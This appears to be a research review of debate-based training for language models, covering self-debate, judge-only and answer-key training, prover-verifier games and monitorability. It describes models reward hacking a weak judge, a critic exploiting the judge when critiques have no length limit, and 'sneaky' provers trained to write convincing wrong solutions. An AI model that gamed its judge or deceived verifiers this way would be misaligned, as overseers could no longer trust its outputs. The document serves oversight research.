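Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train a model for such discussions. The model writes eight answers to a math problem, and the researchers pick two that disagree, usually the two most common. They present one to the model as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model has to list the conflicts, criticise the faulty steps, and then either defend its answer or switch. The researchers use an answer key to reward both the first answers and the revised ones. The copies of the model are cooperating, since neither gains when the other makes a mistake.

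The researchers compared this method with DAPO, the improved version of GRPO, which trained the same models only to answer. Averaged over four mathematics tests, accuracy on single answers with no discussion was 30.8% with DAPO and 32.3% with this method for Qwen2.5-3B, 51.1% and 52.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and 52.7% and 56.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. When the researchers chose the pairs of answers at random instead, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50.6%, slightly below its score with DAPO.

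Part of the gain may come from extra training. The comparison models made about 2,048 attempts per step, while the two larger self-debate models made the same number plus up to 1,024 attempts at revising. A shorter run with Qwen3-4B-Base gives a fairer comparison. It stopped after 125 steps instead of 200, for a total of at most 384,000 attempts, against about 410,000 for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues report this run's accuracy when five copies of the model vote. The copies scored 51.8% when they voted on their first answers, compared with 52.8% for copies with ordinary training. After one round of discussion, they scored 55.8%, compared with 52.9%. With roughly the same number of attempts, practice at criticism clearly improved accuracy after discussion and changed the accuracy of direct answers little, even though the model had three eighths less practice at answering.

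In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the copies also cooperate, but there is no answer key. Three copies answer, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Training treats the majority's final answer as correct and makes responses that gave that answer more likely and the others less likely, so the method rewards agreement.

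Rewarding the majority answer can train the model towards a wrong one. In one problem, a car uses 4 gallons to travel 100 miles, and the model has to work out how far it can go on a 12-gallon tank. Before training, one copy of the model correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, which became the consensus. In a sample of 742 problems, however, 68% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28% of minority responses.

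The improvements on single answers are large. Llama-8B went from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH, a set of high-school problems, and from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K. But Samanta and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens. Untrained models often hit that limit, and training taught them to write shorter answers. Qwen-2B gained 15.2 points on MATH with the limit (from 11.6% to 26.8%) but 6.3 points without it (from 38.9% to 45.2%). On GSM8K, its gain shrank less, from 27 points to 22. A Llama-3B model trained on three datasets gained nothing on GSM8K once it could use 512 tokens.

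The paper attributes most of the improvement to better reasoning, and for Qwen-2B on MATH it attributes none to finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's rise from 11.6% to 38.9% when it had enough room to finish its answers.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of practice at discussion. They trained some models with the other copies' arguments in view and others on the same kind of labels without those arguments. Seeing the arguments did little for the accuracy of first answers, which the models gave alone. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, it changed that accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.9 points, with an average of −0.4. After a round of discussion, the models trained with the arguments were on average 2.3 points more accurate than the others.

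Unlike these studies, *SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Guertler and colleagues, makes copies of a model compete. It trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games, aiming to improve their general reasoning. The rules of each game determine the winner, so there is no judge to fool. The players also don't criticise answers to a question, so any improvement would show that competition can help, not that criticism does.

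### What majority voting explains

Critics of multi-agent discussion argue that most of its benefit comes from majority voting. If five copies of a model each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will be right 68% of the time. The majority vote is then 8 points more accurate than a single copy, without any discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li made this objection precise in 2025 with a model of discussion that Liu and colleagues build on. Each agent keeps a running score for every possible answer, and p is the correct answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the other agents' answers to its scores. If the others are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of p stays the same. Discussion then doesn't improve the answers on average, and only the vote at the end helps.

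Liu and colleagues add a term for the agent's own criticism of what it has read:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid\text{past}] = p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_{t-1}+C}.$$

Here S is the agent's total score so far, and C is the amount it adds each round. δ measures how much more weight the agent's criticism gives to the correct answer than its current belief does. Discussion has no benefit on average when δ is zero. It helps when δ is positive, but less each round because S keeps growing.

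Their experiments are consistent with this. For the three models with ordinary training, a round of discussion changed accuracy by 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6 points compared with a vote on the first answers. After self-debate training, it added 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points. So voting explains nearly all of the ordinary models' gains as a group, but not the trained models' gains.

This comparison still favours discussion, because five copies that answer and then revise produce ten responses, while the vote counts only five. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues let the self-debate models vote on 32 direct answers per question, or 4 on MATH500. Voting averaged 37.4%, 60.2% and 65.0%, compared with 35.8%, 57.7% and 61.6% when the same models used discussion. The tests used different software and numbers of samples, so they don't settle which method is better for the same amount of computation. Even so, voting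 or letting the model think for longer is a better first use of extra computation at answering time than discussion.

The objection is much weaker for models that answer alone, since a single answer involves no vote. Voting can still explain such gains indirectly, when it supplies the training labels. Samanta and colleagues therefore also trained models on votes taken before any discussion. With the same training algorithm, training on labels and arguments from discussions gave better single answers than training on these votes in all eight comparisons. On MATH, for example, Llama-8B scored 36.0% before training, 39.7% after training on votes, and 53.1% after training on discussions. When the votes were used with a different algorithm, training on discussions still gave better answers in six of eight comparisons.

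These comparisons did not use equal amounts of computation either. Training on discussions took 0.7 to 1.7 hours of GPU time, while training on plain votes with the same algorithm took less than 0.6 hours. Since seeing the other copies' arguments in training made little difference to first answers, the advantage probably comes from discussion producing better training examples. A model that never learned to criticise would also benefit from those examples.

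### Models that already check their work

Reasoning models trained with an answer key often recheck their steps before answering. If direct training already teaches them this, separate practice at criticism may add little.

Results for the smaller models in *Trust, But Verify* don't support the premise of this objection. Training only to solve problems made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at scoring its own solutions, from 50.5% before any training to 46.6%, which left plenty of room to improve. Practice at checking raised that score to 69.2% but raised accuracy at solving by only 1.2 points, so poor checking was apparently not what limited the model's answers.

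The benefit was greater in larger models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models had less to gain. Between the smallest and largest models, it grew from 0.4 to 1.2 points in *Trust, But Verify* and from 1.5 to 3.6 points in *Learning from Self-Debate*. These differences are small and may be noise. Both studies started from base models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models that have already had long training in reasoning.

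If the objection is right about those larger models, it also weakens the worry about capacity. A model that already looks for flaws in its own reasoning has learned much of what a critic needs, so learning the critic's role should displace less of its existing ability. Debate would still have to teach it how to persuade a weaker judge, and none of these experiments with solving, checking or discussion trained a model to do that.

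## Experiments that train by debate and by direct reward

In 2026, two teams trained language models to argue before a weaker judge and measured how this affected the models' answers. A third team imitated such training by selecting the best of many outputs. Earlier studies had mostly measured the judge's performance. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) told each debater which answer to defend, so the debaters had no opening answer of their own that could get better or worse. Elasky and colleagues also scored only the judge, and they trained no debaters.

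### Three ways of training one model

Kenton and colleagues started every run from the same model, roughly equivalent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already learned from example responses. They used a private collection of problems similar to those in the AIME, half for training and half for validation. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed and could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

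They compared answer-key training, judge-only training and debate with a single short critique. The table shows each method's accuracy on the validation problems at its best point.

| Arrangement | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Judge-only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this by saying that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the distance between judge-only training and the answer key, and debate covered a little less than half of it:

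$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

The percentage depends on the starting point. The untrained model scored a little under 66.7%. Answer-key training raised that score by at least 10.6 points and debate training by at least 8, about three quarters as much. This fraction measures how much of the gain remains when debate replaces the answer key, while the 45% measures how much a critic adds to a judge.

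These are also peak figures. For each run, the team chose the training step with the best validation results, which a developer could not do without an answer key. After the peak, accuracy fell in the judge-only runs but levelled off under debate, so debate's advantage would be larger than 2.1 points for a developer who has to stop at an arbitrary late step. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak.

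### Why debate kept its peak

To follow the judge's performance during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict agrees with the answer key and around 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

As before, t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The share of all answers that are right is p, and the share that the judge accepts is a.

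Suppose 750 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 675 of the right solutions and 100 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.52, and the average reward is 0.775. If the model then becomes more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 735 right solutions and 200 wrong ones. The average reward would rise to 0.935, while the MCC would fall to 0.32.

In the judge-only runs, reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, and the MCC declined steadily. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

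One late solution from judge-only training shows what the judge was missing. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in the order 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch. In how many different orders might the remaining letters be typed afterwards? The model assumed that letter 9 was always still to come and would always be typed first, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can fit into the order in k + 1 places or be missing from it, so the correct count is

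$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The judge repeated the model's reasoning, including the false assumption, and accepted 128.

In a debate run, the critic caught an equally well-hidden mistake. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of the sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z, where x, y and z are positive and the two sums add up to 8. The answerer gave about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no positive numbers could produce the first sum this answer relied on, because the three ratios in that sum have to be the roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root at that value. The objection is correct (the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97), and the judge ruled against the answerer. A judge would have been unlikely to notice from the number alone that 15.86 was too small.

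Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate reached a higher peak accuracy because the judge stayed informative for longer, so the model kept learning mathematics instead of persuasion. They say they do not fully understand the mechanism or why accuracy then levelled off below the answer-key result.

In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of the critic's visible arguments, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed. They solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and accuracy was similar under all three limits. But a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so some of the gap between training by debate and training with the answer key could come from objections that the critic had no room to make.

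### Slower learning

Debate took more steps to reach its peak. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, it had a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions, so by a crude estimate each step moved the answerer an eighth as far as a step of judge-only training would have. (Many training algorithms rescale their updates, so the true ratio may be quite different.)

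This makes the stability result harder to interpret. A model that learns slowly is also slow to learn to exploit its judge, so debate's accuracy might have stayed stable only because training stopped before it could fall. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would have tested this, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one.

Two of their other results make this explanation less likely. First, in matches between earlier and later versions of the players, the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the answerer for roughly the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. Validation accuracy levelled off at about the same time, so debate training had stopped producing consistent gains well before it ended. Second, when the team gave debaters a weaker judge, presumably at the same low learning rate, the judge's verdicts were much less robust, so learning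 slowly was not enough to keep them robust.

### Changing the judge and the critic

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. With this judge, judge-only training did worst, debate with a single critique did better, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. The accuracy of this last method was close to that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge.

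This is some evidence against the capacity worry. The rebuttal gives the network a third role to learn and leaves only about a third of each batch to train the opening solution. If the network were short of capacity for two roles, adding a third should have made its solutions worse. Instead they improved, apparently because the judge made better decisions. Sharing the network could still have made the solutions slightly worse, if the better verdicts more than made up for it. With the full-strength judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage from a rebuttal, because the judge's performance wasn't declining without one.

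The model's starting instructions mattered much less than the reward. When a prompt told the answerer to produce convincing wrong solutions, its accuracy began far lower, but training brought it to a similar peak. With the weakened judge, telling both players to mislead made the judge's verdicts worse but left the answerer's peak accuracy about the same.

Another experiment tested whether the model could learn to be a better critic than it was in debate. The team fixed a set of solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained only the critic, using the answer key to set its rewards. In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and it became reasonably good at this on solutions to new problems. In the other, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The model can evidently learn to recognise errors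 in these solutions. Getting the judge to accept its conclusions was harder, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed them.

In that second task, the critic had to persuade the judge that right solutions were right and that wrong ones were wrong, whereas a debate critic always argues against the solution. Even so, if a model that knows the correct verdict struggles to convince the judge of it, a better critic may not bring debate much closer to the answer key unless the judge improves too.

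The team also tried two ways to help the judge without a critic. In one, they showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this setup faster than it exploited ordinary judge-only training. In the other, they used the numbered-steps format, which was meant to let the judge check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. That looks like the reward hacking in their other runs, which can happen without a shortage of capacity. Training with the same format and an answer key would show whether capacity also contributed, because if numbering the steps takes capacity away from mathematics, accuracy should suffer even when the reward is perfect.

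### Debate between smaller open models

Wells and colleagues compared the same three kinds of reward using models that anyone can download. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct wrote the solutions and critiques, and Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH. The judge decided after one critique in the shorter debate format, and after a reply from the answerer and a final response from the critic in the longer one.

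In each training step, the model debated 64 problems eight times each. The team compared every reward with the average for the same role on the same problem, so a critic's success affected the answerer only through the verdict. The team estimated that more than half of the text that trained the model in the longer format came from the critic's turns.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in all the runs. With the Llama judge, both debate formats produced accuracy between that of judge-only and answer-key training, as the team had expected. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the accuracy curves were not clearly separated.

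The merged curves may be the most informative result so far on capacity. At the start of training, the Qwen judge classified solutions almost perfectly, so its verdicts were nearly as good as an answer key. Training a model to answer and criticise under such a judge is close to training both roles with an answer key, which neither team deliberately did. Even with this judge, debate did not fall visibly behind answer-key training, as it should have if learning to criticise had taken much capacity from answering. The comparison is rough because it rests on a single run of each arrangement, a difference of a point or two would be hard to see, and in the longer format the Qwen judge came to reject more correct solutions as training went on.

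The Llama judge got worse much faster. In the longer format, its agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 steps because the critic had learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions. Solution accuracy still kept rising, which can happen as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones, it misjudges most of the right ones, but a right solution still earns 0.06 more reward on average. Once the critic wins regardless of the solution, right solutions no longer earn more than wrong ones, so training stops favoring them. This may be what happened when Google DeepMind's critic had no word limit.

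Wells and colleagues say that they cannot claim one method performs better than another, and they offer the runs as an illustration. Every curve comes from a single random seed. They worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for judge-only training, and did little to improve the Llama judge. They also had no run with a fixed critic, which could have shown whether training the critic contributed anything.

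Kenton and colleagues also criticize the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit, as it did in the experiments on cooperative discussion that capped answers at 256 tokens. Learning mainly to be briefer doesn't require much of a network's capacity, so a harder task might reveal a loss of capability that this one could not.

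Wells and colleagues put the cost of a 100-step run at about $250, so repeating the experiment with four arrangements and three seeds each would cost only around $3,000.

### Selecting answers instead of training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study debate rewards. They selected the outputs that a reward would favour, without changing the model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be right.

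Selecting the best of n means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom is selected with probability

$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. Raising n simulates more training. The same procedure works for the critic, except that it favours the critiques that lower the solution's score the most. Because n is set separately for each role, the researchers could strengthen the answerer and critic independently, which is difficult when both share weights.

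The test set had 28questions from three sources: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When selection used only the judge's score, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems because the solutions the judge scored highest were more often wrong. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal as well improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs.

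The critic's text might have helped only because it added computation. To check, Arcadia Alignment let the answerer use as many thinking tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate was still more accurate than extra thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but less accurate on the Lean proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques did not measurably change overall accuracy, but it helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques gave a specific input on which the program failed. One problem asks how long a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique also got 6, through a miscalculation, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique said the answer was 4 and called the formula wrong,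 and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the critique had also miscalculated. The true average is 5 steps, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other.

In a follow-up, the researchers tested two uses of additional critiques separately. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from steadier verdicts, and less from how hard the critic tries to win.

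An ordinary critic doesn't need to share weights with the answerer, so this result would remove the concern about capacity if it held in training. Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen critic suggest the opposite, but both results could be true. Best-of-n selection chooses among solutions that an untrained model already writes, and an ordinary critic may be good enough for those. Over thousands of updates, a model can find new ways of winning that work on every question, and a frozen critic never learns to counter them. Arcadia Alignment lists as a limitation that the method cannot be used to study such general habits. The critics also could not reason privately before writing, and the judge had to answer in a single word. When one judge was allowed to reason first on the programming problems, the conclusions changed little.

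The study can't measure a loss of capacity, because no weights changed. But it shows that a judge's reward can lower accuracy, and that a critic can restore it, without the model learning anything new. Similar changes in accuracy in the debate experiments could therefore occur without the roles competing for capacity in the network.

### What explains the remaining gap

In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate training scored 2.6 points below answer-key training, and some of that difference may be due to chance. The answer-key result comes from one run. For debate, the team pooled four runs with different word limits and prompts because the runs behaved similarly. If the published intervals are roughly symmetrical, the true difference is between about 0.8 and 4.4 points. The share of the gap that debate recovered could then be between about a sixth and three quarters.

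Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics count several attempts at one problem as independent. Attempts at a very hard problem tend to all fail, so eight attempts at it provide less information than single attempts at eight problems. They therefore call the reported 99.87% probability that debate beats judge-only training overconfident. The ranges also don't account for how much a second answer-key run might have differed from the first, although Kenton and colleagues expect such runs to vary less because the key always gives the same reward. However, some of the uncertainty about how hard the problems are may cancel out if every arrangement used the same problems.

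If the gap is real, the judge could account for all of it. Judge-only training scored 4.7 points below training on the answer key, even though that network had only one role to learn. A weak judge alone can therefore reduce accuracy by almost twice as much as debate did. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) supports this theoretically, proving that a small number of mistaken verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns. It also identifies cases in which setting two debaters against each other is not the best way to learn from a judge, so some of the loss might come from the rules of the debate.

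The training settings are another possible cause. Debate training used a lower learning rate, less practice at answering per step and a critic with a word limit, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The lower learning rate could have helped, since smaller adjustments sometimes give a better final result.

Interference or a shortage of capacity could also account for part of the gap. If we take the figures at face value and assume that a judge's reward is never better for learning than an answer key, sharing the network can't have lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. That assumption is plausible but not certain. In the answer-key run, the model did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, and this difference was smaller when a judge set the reward. Answer-key training also did worse on validation with only a fifth of the training problems. A shortage of problems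 was thus limiting even the answer-key run, the supposed upper limit, and with more problems the network might have scored above 77.3%.

None of these experiments trained both debate roles with an answer key. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a method that comes close. A single network answers a question, argues against its answer whether or not it was right, then rules on the argument and answers again. An answer key scores both the answers and the ruling, but training adjusts the weights only for the answering turns. The network is therefore trained to judge and withstand objections but never rewarded for raising good ones, so the method doesn't test whether training in the critic's role reduces capability.

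Replications are also missing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the work on training models through debate and cites only the 2024 reading-comprehension study and the two experiments from 2026.

A partial test could start from existing debate-trained models. Once a model's accuracy has levelled off at around 74.7%, the developer could replace the judge with an answer key for both roles and continue training. If the answers improved to about 77% and the critic stayed as good at spotting errors, the judge would have been the obstacle, since the network could evidently learn both skills. If the answers improved only as the criticism got worse, the two roles would be competing. If accuracy did not change, the developer could next adjust the learning rate and how each batch is divided.

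## Answers that cannot be explained, and the cost of waiting

Even if better experiments confirm that debate-trained models are a few points less accurate than directly trained models of the same size, developers might still be wise to prefer them. In their third reply to the capacity worry, Irving and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may be too dangerous to use if nobody can explain its answers. Waiting for debate to produce strong agents would then "realize most of the value as long as the delay is acceptable".

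This argument makes four assumptions:

1. People have less reason to trust an answer that nobody can explain.
2. Debate training produces answers that the model can defend.
3. The right answers lost through lower accuracy are worth less than the harm avoided.
4. Developers can afford to wait.

### Why an explanation may be missing

Sometimes a model gives an answer that neither it nor any person can explain. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. The network has learned some regularity in the orbits, but it outputs only positions.

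Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that we can't get out of a model in this way. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next. A model that predicts this well may contain a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But nobody can check a report of her thoughts, so a reward can't reliably separate a true report from a false but plausible one.

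Debate does little for answers that a model can't explain, because the model will either lose the debate or learn to answer "I don't know." Christiano, who helped invent debate, came to doubt that it could be enough on its own for very capable models, because they would eventually know things that no debate would reveal.

In other cases the model could explain its answer but nobody asked, so a follow-up question may be enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The answers helped a second model, the monitor, predict the first model's behaviour more accurately. The monitor improved more when it could read the reasoning that the first model wrote before replying than when it saw only the reply. These results are preliminary, but they suggest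 that people don't need debate just to obtain an explanation. Debate's advantage is that it gives another model an incentive to attack the explanation.

The worst case is a false explanation that persuades the judge, as happened in the letter puzzle from judge-only training. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither player can find, is even harder to catch. Christiano describes a general way that training could produce false explanations. A model that understands its trainers well can predict which reply they would find most believable and give it. When the trainers can't check the reply, this earns at least as much reward as honesty.

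Debate is most useful against false explanations and least useful when no explanation exists, which is the case the third reply was meant to address.

### When people can do without an explanation

If a model writes a proof in Lean, a program can check every step. A mathematician who has confirmed that the formal statement means what she intended can rely on the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. For this kind of work, the first assumption is false, and there is no reason to accept a less accurate model.

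Advice on long-term policy is different. If a model recommends a pension reform, the effects may take decades to appear, and nobody will ever see what the alternatives would have done. People must judge the advice mostly by the reasons for it. The model's high accuracy on mathematics doesn't help them judge it much, because that accuracy was measured on questions with known answers.

The planet network falls between these cases. Nobody can inspect its reasons, but its predictions can be checked against the planets' observed positions. After a few years, its record justifies trusting its predictions for the same planets over the same number of days. The record is much weaker evidence about where the planets will be in a thousand years.

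Even where explanations matter, they have to catch enough mistakes to make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose a directly trained model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and people can't identify its 5 mistakes. A debate-trained model answers 90 correctly, and its explanations allow people to catch 7 of its 10 mistakes. If a right answer is worth 1, a rejected answer is worth 0, and acting on a wrong answer costs c, debate is better when

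$$90-3c>95-5c,$$

which means that c is greater than 2.5. If people also reject 5% of the right answers because they don't understand the explanations, c has to be greater than 4.75. If they catch only half of the mistakes, both models leave 5 undetected, and the directly trained model is better whatever c is.

A bad film recommendation is about as harmful as a good one is helpful, but the harm from a wrong dose of a dangerous drug can far exceed the benefit of a right one. The third assumption is therefore plausible for high-stakes questions, if the explanations help people find mistakes. The case for debate is stronger if a directly trained model's mistakes are concentrated where they do the most harm, as they might be if the model had learned to deceive its judge.

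### What debate training teaches a model to defend

Irving and colleagues give an example of how a model might defend an answer to someone who knows much less. Two players disagree about a step in category theory, a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both accept that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that the second object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the first object is unique too. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find the example unsettling, and they leave open whether people can judge such debates well. They write that if people can't, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

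The debates researchers have used for training demand much less. In the main game Kenton and colleagues studied, an answer had to survive only one short critique. Surviving it makes the answer somewhat more trustworthy, but doesn't guarantee that the model could justify the answer to a person who kept asking questions.

Users who see only the opening answer have to trust it because of how the model was trained, unless it includes an explanation they can check.

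### How much accuracy a checkable solution costs

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it also has to write solutions that others can check. They call a solution legible if readers can understand it well enough to spot any errors. Their method is related to debate but has no critic. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a small model, the verifier, scores the solutions. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

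Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier studies solutions that an answer key has marked right or wrong, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover learns two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
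3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the sneaky prover has to find new tricks.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, and only the collection of solutions carries over.

For comparison, the team trained the same prover on the answer key alone. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible, although the final answers were right. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that human contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

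After the prover-verifier game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, but the game raised accuracy only half as much as training on the answer key did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with the answer key. Even if people caught all of the game-trained model's mistakes and none of the other model's, the game-trained model would be the better choice only if acting on a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good.

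Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, by analogy with the alignment tax. It is probably too high an estimate of what explanations have to cost, because the reward deliberately put persuasion ahead of correctness. Let V′ be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for the same problem and role. The prover's reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}sV' & \text{if } V'>0\\-1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

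where s is 1 if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore got −1 for a right solution that scored just below average, but only −0.5 for a wrong solution that scored 0.5 above average. The team chose this rule because a reward that put correctness first made training less stable. As with the numbered-steps format, the loss may come from the reward and not from the clearer presentation.

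Sharing one network between the two roles may also have lowered accuracy. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this was because the same weights were being trained to be sneaky. This is one of the few signs of interference between roles in a trained language model. Interference could be much weaker in debate, though, because a debate critic practises finding errors rather than getting problems wrong, as the sneaky prover does.

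The verifier's size also mattered. Training with a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor tuning as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A debate judge might have similar problems.

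They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned roles. The verifier became harder to fool, but a pilot study with design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. Solutions that score well with a model judge are therefore not necessarily easier for people to check.

### Letting another model write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the model lost accuracy because its reasoning and its explanation were the same text. They proposed training one model to find the answer and another to turn the first model's reasoning into a legible justification.

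Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver based on Llama-2-7B solely to answer grade-school problems correctly. A translator then rewrote each solution so that a weaker verifier could check it. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer and, as in the original game, was also trained in a sneaky role.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
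| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator was trained to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time on new problems, which preserved nearly all the accuracy. It matters more whether its explanations help people catch the 43% of answers that are wrong, but Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They report only that the translations became shorter and better organised. They also note that the ordinary game may have done so badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution.

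A translator can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, even the faithful translator tries to trick the verifier. Only a good verifier prevents this, and they trained theirs with an answer key, which doesn't exist for the tasks that motivate debate.

A translation also may not show how the solver found its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model reached the result. It matters more for policy advice, because if a model recommended a reform for one reason and a translator supplied a better-sounding one, readers could be misled about what the advice depends on.

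Separating solving from explaining still weakens the case for expecting debate to cause a large loss of capability. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained already reason privately before writing the solution that the judge sees. The same weights produce both, but the debaters don't have to do their mathematics in a form that a weaker model can follow.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

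If people can read a model's private reasoning, they may be able to trust a directly trained model without debate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, studies monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the property that it correctly flags by the share of cases without the property that it correctly clears. Random guessing scores 0.25, while a monitor that gets 90% of both kinds of case right scores 0.81.

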